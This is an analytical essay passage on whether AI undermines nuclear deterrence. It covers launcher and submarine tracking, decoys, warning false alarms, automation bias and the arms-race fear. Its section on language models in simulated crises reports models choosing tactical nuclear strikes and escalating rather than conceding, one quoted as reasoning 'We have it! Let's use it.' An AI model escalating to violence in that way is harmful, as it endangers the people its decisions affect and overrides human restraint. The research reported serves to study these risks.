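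Horowitz's main objection is that knowing where a launcher is at one moment isn't enough. The attacker still has to send the location to a weapon, launch it and wait for it to arrive. After a missile flight of 30 minutes, a launcher driving at 50 km/h could be anywhere within 25 km of its last known position, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys vehicles within 5 km, the attacker needs at least 25 warheads to cover that area. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine and takes ten minutes, the attacker needs at least three. Predicting the launcher's route or sending the weapon new coordinates in flight would help.

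The chances of failure accumulate along the chain. If each of the five steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys only 77 per cent of the launchers. Destroying 90 per cent requires a success rate of about 98 per cent at every step. Failures may also occur together, since jamming one communications network could hide many launchers at once.

### The hunt for Iran's launchers

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested parts of this chain. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says US forces used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled targeting platform, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 in a month. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking US forces in November.

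After five weeks of bombing, about half of Iran's missile launchers were still intact, according to US intelligence assessments reported by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. Israeli officials put the figure at 20 to 25 per cent because they left out launchers that Iran couldn't reach in blocked tunnels and caves. The Pentagon called the report "completely wrong". But in May a US official told reporters that Iran had about 75 per cent of its pre-war mobile launchers and had reopened almost all of its underground storage sites, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Kyiv Post's *US Intel Says Iran Retains Most Missile Sites* gives a figure of about 70 per cent, from a separate New York Times report.

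Britzky and colleagues' sources said the launchers survived mainly because of tunnels, and also because crews moved after firing. Image-recognition software is little help in finding a launcher inside a mountain. The attackers also controlled the air and had weeks to search, and a nuclear attacker could not count on either advantage against Russia or China. However, the attackers used conventional weapons, and nuclear weapons might have destroyed more of the tunnels.

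US officials said that Iranian missile fire had fallen by 90 per cent, which was a real military gain. A nuclear first strike has to achieve more, because a launcher that hides for a week can still retaliate.

Israel's shorter campaign against Iran in June 2025 was more successful. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports Israel's claim that it destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force. The paper attributes the result to precise weapons combined with years of infiltration, during which Israeli agents smuggled attack drones into Iran. Agents on the ground can supply locations that satellites miss.

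### Finding submarines

Submarine hunters rely mainly on sound, because light and radio waves don't travel far through seawater. Their best opportunity comes when a submarine has to pass through a narrow stretch of sea, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Sensors placed there could record its faint sound, and AI could help pick it out from the noise of the ocean. Horowitz mentions a US Navy project, Task Force Ocean, that aimed to collect ocean data and train AI to track better than people can.

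A single detection soon goes out of date, because a submarine moving at only 5 knots can be 220 km away after a day. In open water that leaves about 155,000 square kilometres to search, so an attacker has to keep tracking the submarine. Underwater drones might do this, but they would have to be quiet and last a long time on limited power, and they can't easily report a position while submerged. Horowitz thinks even monitoring British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that it would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

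Radar satellites are unlikely to find hidden submarines. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a fast, shallow submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine 100 metres down at 5 knots raises no detectable waves, so AI would have no signal to analyse.

Submarines have not always been safe, though. According to Pimpale, the United States could track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s. China's are vulnerable now, even without AI, because they are noisy. CSIS says China keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol at a time, and that in a crisis American and allied forces would probably confine them to protected waters from which their missiles couldn't reach most of the United States.

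AI could also help scientists discover a new way of detecting submarines. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of the Los Alamos laboratory include this among the problems that AI agents could attack by generating a huge number of ideas and testing them cheaply. They knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they warn that a government which had one would keep it secret. Testing may cost more than they suggest, since a promising method would still have to work at sea. But a navy would be slow to respond if one did. The first of the new American Columbia-class submarines is due to be finished in 2031, eleven years after construction began, and the class is supposed to serve until late in the century.

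### How much detection is enough

Canavan's stability index, which compares the cost of striking first with the cost of being struck first, can show roughly how much imperfect detection matters. The extension below is an illustration and not part of Canavan's model. Let h be the probability that the attacker has the right location for a launcher when the warheads arrive. The number of warheads left to retaliate is then:

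```
S = mM[1 − h(1 − q^(fm))]
```

The attacker fires fm warheads at its best guess for each of the M launchers. A launcher survives if the guess is wrong, and has a chance q^(fm) of surviving if the guess is right. When h is 1, the equation is the same as Canavan's.

The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 missiles on each side with three warheads apiece, but the attacker now divides its warheads between launchers and other targets in whatever proportion is best for it. This raises the index when h is 1 to 0.64, from 0.61 when the attacker had to aim exactly 70 per cent of its warheads at missiles. The second and third columns use Canavan's silo figures, in which a missile has a 0.4 chance of surviving one warhead. The fourth column lowers that chance to 0.1, because launchers are much softer than silos. The last column also assumes 100 value targets instead of 1,000, so that about 100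 warheads do most of the damage a leader cares about.

| h | Warheads left to retaliate | Index, silo figures | Index, soft launchers | Index, soft launchers and 100 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 380 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 720 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 1,070 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 1,420 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2,100 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

With the figures for silos, only near-complete detection creates a strong incentive to strike first. Missing one launcher in ten nearly doubles the retaliation, and at an h of 0.7 it hardly matters who strikes first. This assumes that the attacker can't tell which of its guesses are wrong. If it could, it would concentrate its warheads on the correct ones, and the index at an h of 0.7 would be 0.87.

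The fourth column is less reassuring. If a located launcher is almost always destroyed, an attacker who finds 80 per cent of them still gains a lot by going first, but more than 600 warheads hit the attacker in return. The last column shows the choice as seen by a leader who thinks 100 warheads would ruin the country. The incentive to strike first is then overwhelming if every launcher is found, and almost disappears if one in ten is missed.

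CSIS adapted a 2020 model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang to estimate how much of China's smaller nuclear force would survive an American first strike. It expects no Chinese silos to survive now, and two or three missiles to survive in silos in 2035. Few mobile launchers would survive in peacetime, because most would be in their garrisons. If American surveillance continued to improve, even a much larger force on high alert in the 2030s would keep at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

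In the silo-figures example, 30 warheads would destroy about 3 per cent of the attacker's value targets. CSIS calls an attack of that size devastating for American cities, though some advocates of missile defence hope to intercept attacks that large. The estimate does not account for China launching its silo missiles on warning. CSIS also thinks that a strike on China would use too many American warheads if the United States had to hold half of its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia. Much of the vulnerability in these estimates comes from fixed silos and parked launchers, which an attacker can find without advanced AI.

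### Decoys and deception

The defender can also make launchers harder to recognise. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile ICBM in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think that it could not have been told apart from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads, even in the sharpest satellite images. Camouflage, radar jammers and radar-absorbing materials can defeat other sensors. If the attacker listens for radio signals, the defender can use landlines instead, or use cheap transmitters to send hundreds of false signals for every real one. Generative AI could make the false signals more convincing.

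These countermeasures are especially difficult for machine learning because it depends on examples. A state may never use all of them together in peacetime exercises, so a program trained on pictures of those exercises may fail in a war. An army can correct such failures during a long conventional war, but Fetter and Sankaran doubt there would be time in the days before a nuclear war.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, has argued that AI may help the side hiding its forces. An essay published by the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how AI could insert false images into a satellite feed or give misleading data to the enemy's detection software. Underwater drones could imitate the sound and movements of a missile submarine. Russian and Ukrainian forces already use large numbers of decoys that copy the appearance, heat and radar reflections of real equipment.

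Pimpale replies that a state with a large AI lead could defeat countermeasures faster than its rival could invent them. That may be true of software, but better image recognition doesn't make a tunnel useless, and Pimpale also accepts that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

Attacking the sensors may work less well than fooling them. A rival could once have blinded a surveillance system by destroying a few large satellites, but a constellation of hundreds would survive many losses, and its owner could launch replacements in batches.

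The United States also needs to hide launchers. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) examines how new US Army and Marine Corps missile units could survive Chinese surveillance. The units are meant to attack ships, but the methods would be useful to any state with mobile missiles.

Widespread deception may have mixed effects on stability. An attacker that can't trust its sensors has less reason to strike first. But Geist thinks a world dominated by deception looks incompatible with the usual Western idea of strategic stability. Governments that can't judge the military balance may build more weapons or spy more aggressively to be safe.

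### The fear of being found

Neither side in a crisis would know the real value of h. An attacker can't be sure that its tracking works until it tries a first strike, and Horowitz expects this doubt to make attackers hesitate. The defender can't see what the rival's intelligence agencies know, and a rival that can't find the launchers has no good way to prove it.

A cautious defender may therefore plan for an h above the true value. Suppose it wants 50 launchers to survive and assumes that the attacker will destroy every launcher it locates. The defender needs 100 launchers if it thinks the attacker can find half of them, and 500 if it thinks the attacker can find 90 per cent. If it raises its estimate from half to 90 per cent, it will want 400 more launchers even if the attacker has made no progress. The attacker will see the extra launchers and may not believe that they are only for retaliation.

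The defender could instead disperse the launchers it has, but this could look like preparation for an attack. Fetter and Sankaran add that if satellites can detect crews preparing to leave, a rival who thinks war is imminent has a reason to strike before they go. Keeping some launchers permanently in the field would avoid that danger, but it would increase wear and make custody of the warheads less secure.

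A government can also loosen its launch rules. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a collection that includes Horowitz's article, lists several ways to do this, including launch on warning and letting field commanders decide whether to launch. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discussed AI and mutual destruction in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article and an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. According to their interviewer, Rodriguez, they think AI could encourage arms races and riskier postures even if it never undermines deterrence.

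China's behaviour is consistent with this worry, although it could have other explanations. CSIS finds that Chinese strategists are increasingly concerned about American non-nuclear weapons that could destroy China's nuclear forces. China has been building silos and early-warning satellites, which together would let it launch on warning.

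## Whether AI shortens decisions and weakens human control

A state that plans to launch on warning needs its sensors and the people who interpret them to be right within minutes. AI could lead more states to adopt such plans by speeding up conventional war, and it could change how they judge a warning. Either effect could occur even if mobile launchers and submarines stay hidden.

### Fast wars and early launches

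Militaries want AI partly to fight at what Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, called "machine speed". Software can pick out targets, coordinate drones and draft orders faster than an opponent's staff can react. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz explains that leaders on the slower side may fear that they will lose the war, or be killed, before they can think properly about nuclear weapons. They could respond by planning to launch on warning, or by authorising commanders in advance to fire under certain conditions, known as pre-delegation, so that killing the leader doesn't prevent retaliation.

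Both measures protect the ability to retaliate but make mistakes more likely. People short of time also rely more on quick, intuitive judgement, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes from slower, deliberate thought.

Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt the argument. Governments already plan for nuclear decisions in a war that is going badly and leaves little time. Losing quickly on the battlefield doesn't destroy a country's submarines, so it need not weaken nuclear deterrence. Faster strikes also don't always shorten a war. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning against Iran, yet Iran was still attacking US forces months later. The pressure to launch early is therefore likely to be greatest when a conventional war also threatens nuclear weapons or the systems that command them.

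### The Petrov alarm and Perimeter

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an incoming American missile attack. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought the computer was wrong and correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation if he had passed on the warning.

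The Oko incident shows how much can depend on one person's willingness to doubt a machine. Oko did not use machine learning, so the incident is not evidence of how an AI system would have performed. But a government that trusted its software completely might not have an officer like Petrov on duty, or the officer might no longer feel qualified to disagree with the software.

The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working communications link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Perimeter followed fixed rules and, like Oko, used no machine learning. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether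 the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, and some form of it may still be active.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter a fundamentally defensive system. It may have made Soviet leaders more patient, since a leader who expects retaliation to follow his own death has less reason to act on an uncertain warning. But a single nuclear explosion combined with an unrelated communications failure would have met the same conditions as an attack that killed the leadership. The officer in the bunker would then have had to work out what had happened without being able to consult anyone.

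### What a warning is worth

Early-warning systems already use some automation to detect and track missiles. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon is seeking AI to make sense of the confusion of missile defence. However, Scharre and Depp think that nuclear operations are, for now, "taking a back seat" to the Pentagon's other uses of AI.

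The main technical difficulty in using AI for nuclear warning is a lack of real examples to train it on. Developers can train a program to recognise tanks from thousands of photographs, but no country has ever launched a large nuclear missile attack. Developers would have to train a warning model on simulated attacks, and it could fail in any situation that the simulations left out. An opponent might also feed it false signals or tamper with its training data.

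A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let p be the chance of a real attack on a given day, d the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f the chance that it gives a false alarm on a day without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is:

```
pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)
```

The figures below are invented, and assume that the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks.

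| | Quiet day (p is 1 in 100,000) | Crisis (p is 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm on 1 day in 1,000 | 1% | 91% |
| False alarm on 1 day in 10,000 | 9% | 99% |

On a quiet day, an officer should doubt an alarm even if the warning system is very good. In a crisis, the same alarm means the chance of an attack is well above 60 per cent, the level at which the leader in Ellsberg's example would rather strike first.

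But nobody could be sure of the figures in the bottom row. It takes 27 years to observe 10,000 days, and the few crises in that time might not resemble the next one. False alarms may also be more common in a crisis, when the opponent is moving its forces and jamming sensors. If the false-alarm rate on such days were 1 in 20, the chance that a reported attack was real would be only 17 per cent, but a leader who trusted the system's peacetime record would think it was 99 per cent.

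### How AI could give leaders more time

Faster analysis could also make a mistaken launch less likely. AI might shorten the steps between detecting a missile and the president's decision. The US timeline for an ICBM attack allows at most 28 minutes, of which the president gets fewer than ten. If software saved five of the other 18 minutes, the president would have about 50% more time to think. Horowitz adds that quicker analysis might expose a false warning before anyone acted on it. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the benefit would be smaller against an opponent with few missiles, because there would be less data to sort.

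Horowitz also asks why a military would want to remove people from early warning. Armed forces test their systems strictly, and leaders want to control when a war escalates. These are good reasons to expect caution about fully automatic launch, but they are less reassuring about a system that only advises, because a person can remain in charge and still accept whatever the system advises.

### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

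Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output over better evidence or judgement. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, which Horowitz describes, participants given a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than participants without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, operators of American Patriot missile batteries put too much trust in a system for telling friend from foe, and fired on their own side.

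Horowitz expects trust in a new military technology to go through three stages. The first is overconfidence, when users think the system is better than it is. Automation bias is most dangerous at this stage, because an officer may accept a false alarm or a leader may take risks based on unreliable surveillance. The second is distrust, which often follows accidents or disappointments. Users doubt the technology even as it improves, as when Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better repeating ones. A commander at this stage might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. The third is calibration, when experience has brought users' expectations in line with what the system can do.

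The stages apply to each use of AI separately, so a military could be well calibrated about satellite images and overconfident about early warning. Horowitz allows for setbacks after accidents, and thinks a little distrust of a good warning system may be a useful safeguard. The model doesn't fully solve the problem of early warning, because people become calibrated by seeing a system succeed and fail, and warning crews will see many quiet days but perhaps never a real attack.

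Horowitz's main prediction is that states unsure of their second-strike capability will take the greatest risks with AI. A government that expects to lose most of its weapons in a first strike may accept an unreliable system because it is fast. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by automation than the United States. Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers could reflect its conventional weakness. The US Air Force, by contrast, planned its B-21 bomber with a crew, and the general in charge said in 2016 that he liked having "the man in the loop". Horowitz adds that autocrats may also want automation because they don't trust their own soldiers to obey a launch order.

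Horowitz predicts that states that fear for their launchers will be readier to rely on risky automation. This is plausible, but Horowitz acknowledges that there is little evidence yet, and the Cold War record is mixed. The Soviet Perimeter system fits the prediction, because its purpose was to preserve retaliation if a first strike killed the Soviet leaders. But the United States wrote launch on warning into its war plans even though it had submarines hidden at sea, so a secure second strike doesn't guarantee that a state will wait before launching. If Horowitz is right, better tracking of nuclear forces would add to the danger by also making states readier to accept the risks of automation.

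### Threats that a machine would carry out

Automation might also appeal to a state that wants to frighten its opponents. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer has no instinct for self-preservation. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether people find automated threats more convincing.

Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European members of NATO at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, people keep control of the weapons. In the other, Putin announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect NATO's attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has switched it on.

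Each member of the public saw one version. Members of Parliament saw both, in random order, because there were few of them. The second and third surveys also dropped a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Thought nuclear use more likely if automated | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% for both |
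| Less willing to defy the automated threat | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by 9 percentage points |
| Thought accidental use more likely if automated | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent for the ordinary one. More than 40 per cent still supported military action in each case.

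MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, which is odd because they thought Russia was no more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), also reported that MPs found explicit threats, automated or not, more credible than an ambiguous one.

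The experiments suggest that a reckless leader could gain from automation, but the gain looks modest and inconsistent. The scenario also assumed that intelligence agencies could confirm the system was on. In a real crisis, Putin would have to convince NATO that he had given up control, and NATO might reasonably suspect he had kept an off switch.

### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment on how AI models behave when they make the decisions themselves. Eight imaginary countries, all run by copies of the same language model, interacted for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

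GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent of all actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7 per cent for a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Its stated reasoning for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Every model tended to build up its military, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept, and all five models are long out of date.

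Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in more detail. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both players moved at the same time. Each announced what it intended to do, then chose an action from a ladder of 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Each model played 14 times, counting the game against its own copy twice. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

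| | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one player took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

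GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5.2 never chose strategic nuclear war. The game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, and this was how GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war both times. Only Gemini chose it, in one game.

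The rules also favoured escalation. In each turn, the player who took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The models saw the results after every turn and could learn from them. But the rules didn't force anyone to escalate. In one game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither side went beyond nuclear threats and alerts in 40 turns.

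Models look much more restrained when researchers only ask them for advice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave eight models, again including GPT-5.2, 76 crisis scenarios and asked what a named country should do. The five options ran from no escalation to nuclear use. Each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

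The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. The models chose one of these nuclear options 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when the question also described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

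These experiments provide little evidence about how likely war is when a state uses AI only for advice. None included a leader who could reject a recommendation or advisers who could argue with it. Payne's players competed to win a game, while the models that Jensen and colleagues tested answered single multiple-choice questions. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same questions. Lamparth and colleagues did so in a US–China wargame without nuclear options, and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

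The experiments show that a model's advice can change when a question is reworded or repeated. A staff officer who asks once and passes on a confident answer may not know that a second answer would have been different. Models that seem cautious in ordinary tests may also behave differently under a deadline, when a leader would have the least time to question them.

Shanahan worries that leaders may not know that AI has influenced what they read. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on a conventional war, and the summary might later shape a briefing on nuclear options. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Without this disclosure, a president could have full authority over a launch but unknowingly base the decision on an AI error.

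### Attacks on command systems

Attackers can also use cyber operations against NC3 to corrupt the information leaders see or cut off their orders. AI can help both attackers and defenders, and Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon is adding AI to its own NC3 cybersecurity.

Canavan's stability index assumes that every surviving weapon is used. If a cyberattack instead had an even chance of preventing all retaliation, the index would fall from 0.61 to about 0.38 in the earlier example with 1,000 silo missiles on each side, which means a stronger incentive to strike first. In the example with half of the warheads on hidden submarines, it would fall from 0.94 to about 0.42. Hiding the submarines therefore adds much less stability if an attacker thinks it can prevent them from firing.

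A real attacker could hardly be confident of those odds, since it couldn't test the attack in advance without revealing it. The defender would be uncertain too, and might delegate launch authority in advance or plan to fire earlier, in case its orders didn't get through later.

*Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) considers how a third party could provoke two nuclear powers into fighting. In 2016, a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel said the report was false, and no conflict followed. Johnson thinks that an attack on early-warning systems is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, but that AI will make it easier. Shanahan adds that an adversary could fake audio or video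 of a leader during a crisis. Officials had time to correct the 2016 story, but they might not have time to correct a false report during a missile alert.

The danger is harder to avoid when the same systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. Suppose a country uses the same satellites to guide its missile defences in a conventional war and to warn of nuclear attack. An opponent who wants its conventional missiles to get through has good reason to disable those satellites. The country would then lose its nuclear warning in the middle of a war, and may conclude that a first strike is coming. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act affects the opponent in a way the attacker didn't expect. The United States and Russia have both said that they might use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks of this kind.

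Cyber operations make it even harder to read the other side's intentions. A defender who finds an intruder in a shared network may not be able to tell whether the intruder is spying, preparing to disrupt conventional forces or trying to prevent nuclear retaliation. Faster targeting adds to the risk, because planners who approve a thousand targets in a day have little time to check what else each one is connected to. They can instruct their software to avoid the opponent's nuclear command systems only if they know which systems those are. Even the United States lacks a complete map of its own nuclear command systems, and Shanahan says that conventional and nuclear systems are even harder to separate in some other nuclear-armed states.

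## Why fear of falling behind may drive an AI arms race

Governments could limit the dangers of fast targeting and automated warning by adopting military AI slowly and testing it well. Zatsepina thinks fear is pushing them the other way, and that competition among the United States, Russia and China increasingly resembles an arms race. The argument has five steps:

1. States believe that military AI gives a large advantage.
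2. They can't see how far their rivals have got.
3. Defensive and offensive uses of AI look alike.
4. Each state therefore assumes the worst about its rivals and speeds up its own programmes.
5. The rivals notice, and conclude that they were right to be afraid.

Zatsepina builds on work by Ben Buchanan and James Johnson. In 2017 Buchanan applied the security dilemma to cyber operations, calling the result the "cybersecurity dilemma". Johnson argued in 2022 that AI systems are opaque, change quickly and are hard to verify, so adversaries may assume the worst about them. They might suspect that a program for sorting intelligence is really for pre-emptive targeting, or that it is already part of nuclear command. Zatsepina also quotes the journalist Ross Andersen, who expects any country that puts AI into its command and control to "motivate others to follow suit".

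Zatsepina's evidence is mostly about Russia. Whether the argument also fits the United States and China depends on what those governments have written, bought and built.

### The advantage that governments expect

All three governments expect a great deal from military AI. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that AI "will re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" and ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". The air force secretary, Troy Meink, claimed when introducing the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that American dominance in air and space depended on carrying out the strategy.

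Chinese military writers call war that depends on AI, autonomous weapons and big data "intelligentised warfare". *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) dates the concept's adoption as the main model of future war to the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, published by China's National Defense University. Procurement requests from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) are consistent with that doctrine. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, covering command, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting. According to The Decoder, the same three researchers also found the PLA experimenting with drone swarms, deepfake tools and systems for finding targets on land, at sea and in space.

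Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world". In CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), Samuel Bendett finds that Russian military discussions assume AI will dominate future wars, whatever form they take.

The argument holds if governments believe in this advantage, whether or not it is real, and their belief seems stronger than the results so far justify. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) describes Russia and Ukraine as racing to build AI drones that had not yet transformed the war. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026), Russia narrowed Ukraine's lead in drones during 2025 but made no decisive breakthrough.

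The PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, said in an April 2026 commentary that the American and Israeli campaign against Iran had validated AI's "significant strategic value" (reported by Liu, 2026, in the *South China Morning Post*), although many of Iran's missile launchers survived. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) finds that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut that could make up for their army's lack of combat experience. An army that hopes AI can make up for inexperience has more to fear from a rival's lead in AI.

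### What rivals can see

Scharre (2021) notes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that AI systems are much harder to count than missile silos, which satellites can see. Segal adds in *The AI Balance of Power* that most knowledge of what new models can do is held by the companies that build them. Even the American government therefore depends on those companies to tell it how strong American AI is, and a foreign government presumably knows less. Bendett found it hard to establish whether Russia had used AI weapons in Ukraine at all, and public information about Russian military technology has become scarcer since the invasion.

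The PLA advertises for suppliers, the Pentagon publishes strategies and budgets, and China showed off drones and autonomous combat aircraft at a parade in September 2025, so outsiders can see roughly what each military wants. They have much more trouble judging how well its systems work. An army that requests proposals for target-recognition software, for example, may never have received any that worked.

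Official boasts can add to the confusion about who leads in AI. In 2021 Ruslan Tsalikov, a Russian deputy defence minister, said that Russia already had the potential to become a world leader in the field. But Sokolov, in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, puts Russian-made AI years behind the West and describes its dependence on smuggled chips. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says AI progress can be measured in so many ways that a careful selection can support almost any story. Its own review of the data gave mixed results but pointed to an American lead.

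A government that can't see its rival's progress probably overestimates it more often than it underestimates it, because officials expect more blame for missing a threat than for exaggerating one, and military budgets are easier to defend when the rival looks strong.

### The same software for defence and attack

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American military networks, has used an Anthropic model called Mythos. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder for them to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's own systems. Other officials said tests were under way to see how well the model could hack into highly protected foreign networks. A Chinese official who learned only that the NSA was using Mythos couldn't tell whether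 to expect better American defences or an attack on Chinese networks, so it would be prudent to prepare for both.

The purpose of command software is also ambiguous. The Pentagon has a plan to connect sensors and commanders across all its forces, with AI interpreting the data. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that one of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command systems. This may be meant to give American leaders a clearer picture in a crisis, but a Russian planner could reasonably worry that the same network would help coordinate a first strike.

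Outsiders also have trouble separating civilian research from military work in China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that some Chinese research institutions without well-documented links to the defence sector win military AI contracts. An American analyst therefore has some reason to count an advance in image recognition at such an institution as a military advance.

These examples support Johnson's point about opacity, but some military AI is fairly harmless no matter who owns it. Software that schedules aircraft repairs doesn't threaten a missile submarine, and a short-range drone that shoots down other drones can't reach a silo. The ambiguity matters most in tools that could find launchers or break into command networks.

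### Assuming the worst and speeding up

Hegseth's strategy is the plainest official statement that speed should come first. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". He wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of public release. Vice President JD Vance has raised the concern that pausing US AI development for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", Lawfare reports.

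On the Chinese side, Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI". *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) quotes him as saying that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". Gao isn't a government official, but his remark almost directly answers Hegseth's stated aim of "Military AI Dominance".

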